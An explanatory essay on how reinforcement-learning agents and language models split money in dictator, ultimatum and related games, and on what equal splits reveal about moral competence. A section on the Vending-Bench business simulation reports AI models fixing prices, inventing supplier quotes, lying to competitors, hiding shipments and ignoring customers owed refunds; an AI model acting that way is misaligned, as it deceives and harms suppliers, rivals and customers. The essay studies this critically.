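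The tester still can't tell whether Blue dislikes every dollar of inequality or gets a fixed bonus for exactly equal payoffs. She can find out with a dictator game that offers only 9–1 and 8–2. An agent with a fixed bonus would choose 9–1, because neither split earns the bonus. Blue values 9–1 at 9 − 0.6 × 8 = 4.2 and 8–2 at 8 − 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, so it chooses 8–2, giving up a dollar to reduce the inequality.

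## Language models in the same games

A language model usually gives half when asked in one sentence to divide 10 dollars with a stranger. Blue, the Fehr–Schmidt agent in the last example, also gave half, but of the 10 dollars, only the 5 it kept counted towards its reward. A language model receives no money for its answer, and it is usually no longer learning when it is tested, so giving money away doesn't reduce its reward either.

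The model also starts with information about the dictator game, because in pretraining it learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, including textbooks and papers that describe the game and what people do in it. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, usually with two kinds of reward. One is for answers that human raters prefer, and the other is for solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. These two kinds of training could encourage opposite choices. Raters may like an even split, while a model trained to calculate correct answers may work out that a dictator earns the most by keeping everything.

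A tester can still fit a β to the model's choices, but the fitted value only describes a pattern in the model's answers. To find out how training contributed to that pattern, she has to compare versions of the model that were trained differently.

### What the models give, and how much the wording matters

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the dictator game to eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote ten neutral versions of the question and asked each version ten times, for up to 100 answers per setting. They also varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's question), the sum or the unit, with eight versions of each. Each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, and the researchers dropped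 refusals and unusable answers.

Most models typically split the money equally in all these settings. When they didn't, they tended to give more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen leaned more often towards keeping it.

Gifts of more than half are hard to reconcile with a trade-off between money and fairness. A Fehr–Schmidt dictator, for example, never gives that much. A language model that gives more than half may not be treating the money as its own. Einwiller and colleagues list a lack of self-interest as a possible explanation, along with training biases and a habit of choosing fairness as the safe answer.

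Some changes in wording had large effects. The system prompt from DeepSeek's own product made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, whereas Claude's had little effect. Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although they are the same currency. It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, while people give a smaller share. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku gave close to half throughout. A tester using only one wording could have reported almost any level of generosity for Gemini, so testers should use several wordings and report the results for each.

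### Does reasoning make a model less generous?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether this changes how models play. It begins with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way by default, in a four-player public goods game. Each player either keeps an endowment or contributes it. Contributions are doubled and divided equally among the four players, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives the other three players $1.50 in total.

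GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 58%. Since the model is the same in every condition, its training can't explain the difference. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from a selfish goal that was in the model's steps but not in the question. Repeating the experiment with fixed steps that don't mention a goal would show how much.

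Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies, with 100 trials for each model in each game.

| Plain model and reasoning model | Average gift as dictator, plain | Average gift, reasoning | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, plain | Cooperation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 95% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 29.7% | 96% | 3% |
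| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41.0% | 32.1% | 100% | 96% |

The reasoning model gave less in all four pairs, but the pairs don't all test the same thing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one model with its reasoning setting switched on or off, so its 9-percentage-point drop shows the effect of reasoning before answering, not of additional training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 come closest to showing the effect of training. DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But V3 had its own further training, and R1 also reasons before it answers, so the 21-point drop combines several causes. GPT-4o and o1 may differ in many other ways.

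Behaviour also differs in ways that the averages don't show. The o1 model gave nothing in 16 of its 100 trials. Li and Shirado report an average of 42.0% and a standard deviation of 18.3 points, which is what o1 would produce if it gave exactly half in the other 84 trials. So o1 seems to have given either half or nothing. R1's average of 27.6% is almost the same as the human average of 28.3%, but its standard deviation is only 4 points. R1 gave a little over a quarter nearly every time, whereas people's gifts vary widely, so the similar averages don't show that R1 plays as people do.

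As responders, the models mostly accepted low offers. On average, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would accept offers as low as 10% of the sum, and o1 would accept 7%. Under the acceptance-threshold formula, 10% corresponds to an α of 0.125, far below the weighted human average of 0.467. R1's threshold was 22%, for an α of about 0.39. Reasoning made Claude stricter in this game too. R1's threshold was higher than V3's, but it should have been lower if reasoning simply made models maximise their own money. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family but that its effect on punishment depended on the game and the model.

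A language model's choices can also depend on the order of the options rather than the amounts. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off, and compared the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. In choices between a sure sum and a gamble, Qwen3-4B with thinking on almost always took the option worth more on average, while models that answered without thinking often hardly responded to the amounts. In one of the tasks, Olmo 3 7B Instruct appeared to be neutral between known and unknown odds, but it was largely following the order of the options. Testers should therefore shuffle the splits they offer, because a model that always picked the second would look fair if 5–5 always came second.

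The same researchers tested whether emotions change the models' decisions in the ultimatum and dictator games, with sums from 5 to 15 dollars. As a responder, each model faced all 47 whole-dollar offers below half the sum. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B rejected more unfair offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, and gave more as a dictator when they induced sadness. People shift in the same directions in the studies that Tak and colleagues cite. These results are changes from a neutral condition, so they don't show whether thinking itself makes Qwen3 more or less generous. Some of the ultimatum prompts also included an instruction to maximise the model's payoff, so a rejection rate pooled across all the prompts combines decisions made with and without that instruction.

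The missing experiment is to test one model on the same questions before and after each stage of its training, with the same amount of reasoning. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes versions from the intermediate stages.

### Changing a gift from inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the model for whatever produces the gift. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model with public weights. They calculated the gift from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. If it gave "50" a probability of 80% and "0" 20%, they would record a gift of 40 out of 100.

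With a neutral prompt, the average gift was 46.4%. It rose to 49.1% when the prompt called the model "a generous decision maker" and fell to 22.1% when the prompt said "selfish" instead of "generous".

They then compared the model's internal activity under these two prompts using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into millions of *features*. Each feature is active for only some texts and often has a recognisable meaning. The researchers looked for features whose activity differed in the same direction between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts across nine pairs with different sums and wordings. They kept the 2,048 with the largest differences, about one in 4,000 of all features.

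To test whether these features affect the gift, the researchers kept the "generous" prompt but set some of the features to their values under the "selfish" one. The most effective group was 328 features that are relatively more active in multi-step reasoning tasks. Replacing their values lowered the gift by 10.3 percentage points, 38% of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Doing the same with a group linked to quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and with a random group of the same size by 0.6.

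Next, the researchers combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could add to or subtract from the model's activity under the neutral prompt. Adding it moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. It also worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money hoping the other player will return some, the model invested 16.4% without the adjustment, 43.2% when they added it and 2.8% when they subtracted it.

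In the ultimatum game, the adjustment raised both the proposer's offers and the lowest offer the responder would accept. Generosity would explain only the higher offers, because a responder who wanted the other player to have more money would accept less. A stronger aversion to inequality would explain both changes, but so would a tendency to answer with about half of whatever sum the prompt mentions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the adjustment hardly changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, which rules out a general shift in numbers, but those puzzles have no sum to divide. A better control would ask the model to divide 100 dollars between two accounts that both belong to it, like the empty seat in the earlier tests. If the adjustment also moved that division towards half, its effect would have little to do with another person.

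Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that many of the features that promote words such as "split" and "equal" belong to the group linked to multi-step reasoning, and they suggest that fairness may be closer to deliberation than to a default response. This seems to conflict with Li and Shirado's results, in which models that deliberated gave less. But the group's label comes from tasks such as school mathematics, not from Llama's reasoning about a gift, and the researchers caution that the label doesn't imply human-like thinking. The group also contains features that promote selfish answers.

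The interventions show that changing these features is enough to change the gift, but not that the features produce the usual 46.4%, since the researchers found the features by asking the model to play a generous or selfish character. Switching the features off under the neutral prompt would test whether the even splits depend on them.

### Training a language model on moral rewards

Instead of adjusting a finished model, a designer can train it with a reward for moral behaviour. Tennant and colleagues did this with Gemma-2-2B-it, a small model from Google, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the reward as

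reward = points from the game + m × moral score of the action

The number m sets how much the moral score counts. In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier simulations, a player facing a cooperator earns 4 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the moral score is −1 for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated and 0 otherwise, then in a single round an m above 1 makes cooperating with such a partner the better choice. The model can now lose points by following the moral score, so during training it has to trade one against the other, as the Q-learning agents did.

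*MoralReason* (2025) reports that Tennant and colleagues' model applied its moral framework in similar games, but describes this as weak evidence of generalisation because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. A dictator game would be a harder test because the recipient has made no move, so a rule against defecting on a cooperator doesn't determine how much the dictator should give. If the trained model gave more than the untrained one, it would have learned something broader than the rule.

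*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tests versions of GPT-4o trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, instead of reinforcement learning. One version learned from examples that maximised the player's own payoff, and another from examples in which a moral term also counted. In the ultimatum game, the version trained on selfish examples proposed an equal split every time. This doesn't show that the training failed, because an equal split may maximise the proposer's payoff if lower offers are likely to be refused. But as a responder, the same version accepted only 56% of the time, which is harder to explain if it was maximising only its own payoff. Both versions also sometimes chose actions that didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player. The researchers suggest that their small and uniform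 set of examples may have introduced biases.

Rewarding a model's actions doesn't control the reasons it gives for them. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* therefore replaces the moral score for the action with a score for the written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another language model, rates the reasoning from 0 to 4 on criteria such as whether it follows a consistent moral rule and whether it supports the chosen action. Nobody has checked these ratings against human moral judgements, so the trained model may learn to write what Claude rates highly. The study then tests the trained models with prompts that assign them a persona, which is sensible because the single word "selfish" more than halved Llama's gifts.

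*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found ethical constraints can make language models cooperate more but may also make them easier for selfish partners to exploit. The Q-learning agents rewarded for cooperating were also easier for selfish partners to exploit.

### Dividing somebody else's money

A user may ask a language model to divide money on their behalf. If the model gives half to a stranger, the user pays for the gift. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked what people consider appropriate in this situation.

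In September 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate it would be for a dictator to choose each of the eleven whole-pound splits of 10 pounds, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). For half of them the dictator was a person, and for the rest it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so the ratings reflect what they thought others would approve of.

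People rated the equal split highest on average, whether the dictator was a person or a model. But for every gift from 0 to 7 pounds, they rated the model's decision lower than the same decision by a person. The gap was 0.21 points for a gift of 4 pounds and 0.20 for an equal split, so people seem to object partly to a model making the decision at all. For gifts of 8 to 10 pounds, the largest, the difference was not significant.

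In a second experiment, in October 2025, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it is to reject an offer in the ultimatum game. They judged a rejection about the same whether a person made it or a model made it on the person's behalf. They found it more acceptable for a human responder to reject an offer from a model than one from a person, but the differences were significant only for offers of more than half the money. They found rejecting a low offer about equally acceptable in both cases.

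The ratings give designers a target, an equal split, but users might choose a different one for their own models. Niszczota and Antoniou point to research on self-driving cars, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their driver to save more lives but didn't want to own one. Someone may also approve of models that share equally but prefer that her own model keep 8 pounds for her. The prompt in a fairness test should state whose money it is, because giving away half of a user's money is a different choice from dividing money that belongs to nobody.

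### When profit is the assigned goal

A model's answers in these games don't reliably predict its answers in other short games. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49% as a dictator but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, gave away 41% but cooperated in all 100. Running a business differs even more from a one-line dictator game, because the model has a goal, makes thousands of decisions and deals with others who may cheat it.

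In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It starts with 500 dollars, and its score is its bank balance at the end. Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists stocking, pricing, handling daily fees and negotiating with suppliers among the model's tasks. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs also reads what the models wrote and did, and in 2026 it found the following conduct.

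| Model | Month | Agreements with competitors | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Fixed prices | Sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices, but less than earlier models | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Fixed prices | Invented a competing supplier's lower quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Broke agreements | Invented supplier bids |
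| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | No collusion | Invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | No collusion | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September | No collusion | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that, in the February results, Opus 4.6 raised the price of bottled water to 3 dollars through its cartel and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors who badly needed stock. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds. These customers resemble recipients in a dictator game because they can do little about the decision.

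Claude's conduct changed from one version to the next, so a fairness result for "Claude" means little unless it specifies the version. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described that model as better aligned than its predecessors but worse at making money. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the newer model had returned to tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

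The September results don't show a simple relationship between honesty and earnings, although Opus 4.8's results alone might suggest that honesty costs money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers, but GPT-6 Sol's balance averaged 14,428 dollars over six runs, Grok 4.7's 10,537 and Opus 5.5's 9,235. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, which had averaged 11,182. The balances don't show how much of this money came from deception. To measure that, Andon Labs would have to run the same model with and without the opportunity to deceive.

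Most of the conduct in the table is also listed as incidents, not rates, so a model that lied once in a simulated year could receive the same description as one that lied every day. The benchmark scores only the balance and has no separate performance score like the one in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Some suppliers in the simulation are also dishonest, and bluffing them in a negotiation is less clearly unfair than refusing a customer a refund she is owed. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 did badly partly because it trusted suppliers too much, in one case paying $2.40 a can for soda.

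Still, the results are a strong reason not to predict a model's business conduct from its even splits. They are weaker evidence that the even splits were insincere, because the business prompt assigns a goal that the dictator prompt usually leaves out. A person might likewise share 10 dollars with a stranger and bargain hard for her employer. The dictator-game studies discussed here also used older or smaller models than those Andon Labs tested in 2026, so the two kinds of result can't be compared for the same model.

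A tester could separate the effect of the goal from that of the setting by putting a dictator game inside the business simulation. The simulation would give the model 100 dollars once and let it pass any part to the owner of a machine in another town, who can't respond and will never deal with it again. Half of the runs would tell the model to make as much money as possible, and half would tell it only to run the business. The tester would then ask the same model to divide 100 dollars in a one-line dictator game, with and without the instruction to make money. If the model gave 50 dollars in both settings without the instruction and nothing in either with it, the goal would explain the difference. If it gave 50 dollars in the one-line game but nothing in the business even without the instruction, the short game would be a poor guide to how the model treats people when running a business.

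## What a fair split shows about moral cognition

Suppose an agent gives away half its money in every test so far, including those in which nobody can refuse its offer. The tester may want to conclude that the agent has *moral cognition*, the mental processes by which people recognise moral considerations, weigh them and act on them. To get there from a split of 10 dollars, she needs an argument like this one:

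1. The agent gives up money for an equal split.
2. When people give up money for an equal split, they use moral cognition.
3. An agent that makes the same choice as people uses the same kind of process, or one close enough to serve as a model of it.
4. Therefore, the agent has moral cognition, or at least models it.

Blue is a useful test case because we know exactly how it works. Its Fehr–Schmidt reward led it to give away 5 of its 10 dollars as the dictator.

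### Whose preference is it?

Blue gives up 5 dollars to split the money equally, but it gives up no reward, because with its β of 0.6 an equal split earns it more reward than keeping everything. A fully trained agent picks whatever earns it the most reward, so it never sacrifices reward. An economist would describe a generous person similarly, as choosing what she values most.

The bigger problem is that the designer chose the 0.6. Mao and colleagues write that adding a term for other players' rewards is equivalent to giving the agent a preference about others. So when Blue gives half, the tester learns that the training worked, but not that reinforcement learning leads agents to value fairness.

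For that, she would need an agent that acquired the preference even though its reward had no term for anyone else's payoff. Red, the money-only agent, doesn't qualify, because it gave nothing once it learned that its partner had no veto. With enough exploration, any money-only agent with a Q-table will do the same.

An agent with a neural network and a memory might behave differently. Mao and colleagues' agents could adapt to new situations after training without receiving any further reward. A designer could reward such an agent only for money while training it with partners that refuse low offers, then freeze its weights and put it in a dictator game. If it gave half to recipients it could see had no veto, but nothing to an empty seat, it would have carried over more from training than its reward required. Even then, it might only be applying a bargaining strategy too widely. None of the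 experiments described so far included this test.

Language models are a better example of acquiring a tendency to split evenly. Their even splits seem to come from the text they learned from and the answers that human raters preferred, not from a penalty for inequality. But unlike Blue, a language model gives up no money of its own when it splits evenly.

A preference that somebody wrote into an agent could still be a moral one. A girl who shares her sweets because her parents taught her to is still being fair, and Mao and colleagues designed their evaluation to ignore whether an agent's behaviour was learned or built in. But the girl can do more with what she was taught. She can apply it to turns on a swing, object to an equal split because her brother did most of the work, or decide that her parents were wrong. Blue's penalty covers only the payoffs that the program passes to Blue, and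 Blue can't extend or revise the penalty.

### Why people refuse unfair offers

In the earlier experiments, human dictators gave less when they could take money or avoid learning the other player's payoff, so some of their gifts depended on social expectations or on how they wanted to see themselves. The motives of people who refuse low offers are also uncertain.

According to the theory of strong reciprocity, people reward kindness and punish unkindness, even at their own expense, out of a single preference for fairness. If so, people who refuse low offers should also be the ones who repay kindness. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012) challenged this link in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* and concluded that refusals are no evidence of strong reciprocity. Blanco and colleagues' data fit this conclusion, since people's dislike of having less than others was unrelated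 to their dislike of having more.

*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that a group of extraordinarily altruistic adults refused unfair offers no more often than a control group. Economists often call such refusals "altruistic punishment", because a proposer who has lost money may treat the next person better. If altruism were the motive, the extraordinary altruists should have refused more often than the controls. People who described themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire did refuse more, although the extraordinary altruists scored no higher on it than the controls. The researchers prefer the term "costly punishment" and suggest that the motive may be social without being prosocial. For example, a responder who turns down 2 dollars because accepting would humiliate her is reacting to how someone treated her, but she isn't trying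 to help anyone.

Refusals may also come from anger. Buskens and colleagues, whose own results favoured preferences over emotions, explain that a responder who prefers equality or punishment gets the outcome she wants by refusing, while an angry one may ignore the consequences. Anger could still have been useful in human evolution, because people treat someone better if they expect her to lose her temper. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* argues that emotion can cause refusals even in anonymous games. An agent that copies people's acceptance thresholds may therefore copy a mixture of fairness, pride and temper.

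### Do fair players act fairly elsewhere?

If equal splits came from a general concern for others, people who share in games should also be more helpful outside them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested this with 363 people in London in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, the working paper for their 2019 article in *Management Science*. Participants played seven games, including the dictator and ultimatum games over 10 pounds. On another day, the researchers paid them 30 pounds in notes and coins and let them leave one at a time. Outside, a research assistant asked each of them either to help carry boxes, to lend a phone, or to donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

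Only one of the 48 correlations between decisions in the games and behaviour outside them was significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. About two thirds of the correlations between the game decisions themselves were significant. People who accepted offers in the ultimatum game tended to give less in the other games, contrary to what Yamagishi and colleagues concluded. But one of the two ultimatum tasks offered everyone an equal split, and roughly one person in seven refused it. Neither a dislike of inequality nor a wish to punish a stingy proposer explains these refusals, so some of these people may have misunderstood the game.

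The experiment is better at ruling out a strong link than a weak one. Each situation outside the laboratory had between 44 and 73 participants, and even with 73, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be significant. Some situations also had little variation to predict, since 88% of people agreed to carry the boxes. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the 2019 article also pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14, with 39.7% of the correlations significant. A correlation that small explains only 2% of the differences between people, and an experiment would need about 400 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

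Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tested whether a more realistic game predicts better. Students divided about 5 euros in one of several versions of the dictator game. A few days later, they walked past a woman collecting for a charity. Each version in the table adds one feature to the version above it.

| Dictator game | Correlation with the later donation |
|---|---|
| Standard game with another student | 0.21 |
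| Recipient is a charity | 0.18 |
| Dictator has also earned the money | 0.58 |
| Dictator also hands the gift to a collector in person | 0.65 |

Having people earn the money made the largest difference. They were generous with money the experimenter had just given them. In the second version, those who later gave the collector nothing had given an average of 1.96 euros to a similar charity. The added features did not improve predictions of who would look into volunteering when invited by email. A game seems to predict behaviour best in situations that resemble it, so to learn how an agent will divide bonuses among employees, a tester should use bonuses that the employees have earned.

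These weak correlations don't show that people split money for selfish reasons. Someone may share with a stranger because it is fair and then ignore a charity collector because she already gives to another cause. Still, an equal split in the laboratory is poor evidence of how fair a person is in general, and the same split alone is no better evidence about an agent.

### Is valuing fairness part of moral cognition?

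Even if people always used moral cognition to choose an equal split, an agent could make the same choice by some other process. Haas tries to connect the two processes with the view that the mind attaches values to justice as well as to money. If one general mechanism handles all of these values, a moral choice partly consists of comparing them, and a system that learns values from reward can model that comparison.

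There is some support for this in psychology. Mao and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Shenhav and Greene, who argue that moral judgements use general valuation mechanisms to combine how likely an outcome is with how large it is. On their account, choosing between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving ten uses the same mechanisms as choosing between a sure dollar and a gamble. Other researchers think that moral cognition consists of specialised systems. If they are right, a general learner such as Blue could match people's choices without using the same process to make them.

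Valuation is only one part of moral cognition on the general view too. The other parts Mao and colleagues list include understanding other people's minds and processing emotions, and Blue does neither. It responds to a number that stands for its partner's payoff, and the mathematics would be the same if the number stood for something else. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for money but deducts 0.6 points for every degree by which one water tank is warmer than another. The agent will pay to keep the tanks at the same temperature, up to a limit, just as Blue pays to keep two payoffs equal. Nobody would call this moral cognition, so moral cognition must require more than weighing one value against another. It also depends on what the values are about and whether the agent understands that at all.

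A test like this leaves out several abilities that people use in moral life, including recognising that a situation raises a moral question. The program gives Blue eleven buttons and calculates the inequality on its behalf. If Blue had to assign night shifts to two nurses, somebody would have to decide how to count a night shift before Blue could compare payoffs.

Moral cognition also involves giving reasons. A person who offers half can explain why, and her partner can disagree, for instance by pointing out that he paid for the lottery ticket that won the money. Blue can't give reasons or respond to them.

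Blue's reward also leaves out inequality between other players. Suppose Blue has no money and watches two other players divide 10 dollars. If they split the money 9–1, Blue is 9 dollars behind one and 1 dollar behind the other, so the average gap in the Fehr–Schmidt formula is 5. If they split it 5–5, Blue is 5 dollars behind both, and the average is still 5. With an α of 1, both outcomes are worth −5 to Blue, so it would not pay anything to prevent the unequal one. A designer could add a penalty for gaps between other players, but would again be deciding for the agent what counts as unfair.

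Blue could lack some properties of moral cognition and still model it, but a model should at least predict what people do. Blue is a reasonable model of how some people trade money against equality, but a poor one of how they respond to intentions. People refuse an offer of 8–2 less often when the proposer had no choice, while Blue would refuse it just as often.

### Moral performance and moral competence

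In February 2026, Haas, the philosopher Joshua May and other researchers published an article in *Nature* about how to test language models for more than acceptable answers. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, the article distinguishes *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The researchers argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when many people use it.

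With a strict partner, Red and Blue perform equally well because both offer half. Red's offer depends only on what its partner will accept, while Blue's also depends on how much its partner gets. The partner's share is a morally relevant consideration, so in this limited sense Blue acts for a moral reason, even though a designer wrote the penalty that makes Blue consider it. But Blue's reward ignores who earned the money, so Blue is sensitive to inequality and not to fairness more broadly.

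With language models, a tester first has to rule out imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the *facsimile problem*, in which a model may reproduce the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Models' training data includes most of the moral test questions that people have written, along with discussions of the answers. The dictator game is an extreme case because it appears in so many textbooks. Haas and her co-authors recommend new questions that a model can't have seen and whose expected answers are hard to guess. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

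A moral question can also depend on many considerations at once. May's example is that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. The researchers suggest building questions with parts that a tester can swap to check both. For the dictator game, she could use changes like these:

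| Change to the question | Should the split change? |
|---|---|
| The other player did most of the work to earn the money | Yes |
| The bank paid the money to the dictator by mistake, and it belongs to the other player | Yes |
| The other player can't afford dinner | Probably |
| It is Tuesday instead of Monday | No |
| The amount is in "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" | No |
| The model picks from a list instead of writing its own answer | No |

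In the bank example, a model that has learned only to answer "half" will keep 5 dollars that belong to someone else. Einwiller and colleagues have in effect already tried changing the currency's name, and Gemini failed. The last row matters because models are brittle. The *Nature* article mentions a case where models gave different, even opposite, answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

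The "probably" in the third row illustrates what Haas and her co-authors call the problem of pluralism. Reasonable people disagree about how much need should count, and standards vary between cultures and between areas of life. The researchers think solving this may take a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models' judgements on real dilemmas matched people's when people agreed, but when people disagreed, the models captured less of the variety in human judgements and relied on a narrower set of values. A model that gives half in a plain dictator game could therefore look more competent than it would in a dispute between merit and need.

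### What existing evaluations measure

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Most of those papers measured performance.

| What the evaluation did | Papers, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asked for a moral verdict | 68 |
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Asked for a justification | 33 |
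| Checked consistency across similar or repeated cases | 28 |
| Tested whether the model weighs the relevant features | 23 |
| Tested whether the model notices that it needs more information | 3 |
| Had the model find the relevant details in raw information | 1 |
| Tested whether the justification was the real basis of the verdict | 0 |

Almost all of the papers used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A one-line dictator game has the same weakness, since the prompt contains little besides the sum, the two players and the choice. To test whether a model notices a question of fairness, a tester could give it a month of a restaurant's records, which show, among many other things, that one waiter had been keeping tips meant for the kitchen. The tester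 would ask for a summary and check whether it mentions the tips.

The zero in the last row bears directly on the facsimile problem. A model's justification is useful only if the model would apply the same consideration in similar cases. This is easy to test with money. Suppose a model gives half and explains that both players contributed equally. The tester then changes the question so that one player contributed nothing, and doesn't ask for an explanation. If the model still gives half, equal contributions were probably not the reason.

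Snoswell and colleagues also doubt that a model's verdicts should be judged against a reference answer, because many moral questions have more than one reasonable answer. They would instead ask whether the verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether the model can justify them, whether it is consistent across similar cases, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. By these standards, models that give 50% and 40% could both pass. A model that gives 50% one day and 10% the next would fail.

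Economic games have the advantage of requiring the model to act. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and they argue that language models understand far more than their behaviour reflects. Their survey concentrates on understanding, whereas a dictator game measures behaviour. A tester can measure both by asking a model which split is fair and then having it divide the money in a separate conversation. A model that calls a 5–5 split fair but keeps 8 dollars understands the standard, or can at least state it, but doesn't follow it.

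Some recent work looks more closely at reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored how well models identify, weigh and combine morally relevant features, using ethicists as the standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes looking instead for structural conditions that any coherent moral agent would have to meet, without a human standard. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that data from MoReBench, a set of moral reasoning problems, suggest that language models reason about morality significantly better than researchers had believed. May, however, does not think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The two views are compatible, because a model can write good moral reasoning that has no influence on what it does.

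### We judge people by their behaviour too

A defender of the argument from fair play can reply that we have no direct access to other people's motives either. Mao and colleagues make this point with their charity volunteer. If we asked him why he volunteers, he might lie or not know, so we infer his motive from what he does. Our verdict then depends on the motive we infer. People tend to judge volunteering to impress a date, for example, as worse than not volunteering at all. If behaviour is enough evidence to judge him, it seems unfair to demand more from an agent.

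*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces this reply to Descartes, who thought that the only reliable sign of thought was the ability to use language appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Both wanted to see behaviour across a very wide range of situations, far more than a single kind of split can show.

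The same behaviour can also be strong evidence about one individual and weak evidence about another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of people who care about fairness give away half the money in the dictator game, compared with 10% of those who don't. When a person gives half, the odds that she cares about fairness become five times as high. Now suppose that a language model would give half 95% of the time whether or not it had any moral competence, because so much of its training text recommends an equal split. When the model gives half, the odds that it has moral competence don't change. The tester applies the same standard to the person and the model, and the conclusions differ only because the alternative explanations do.

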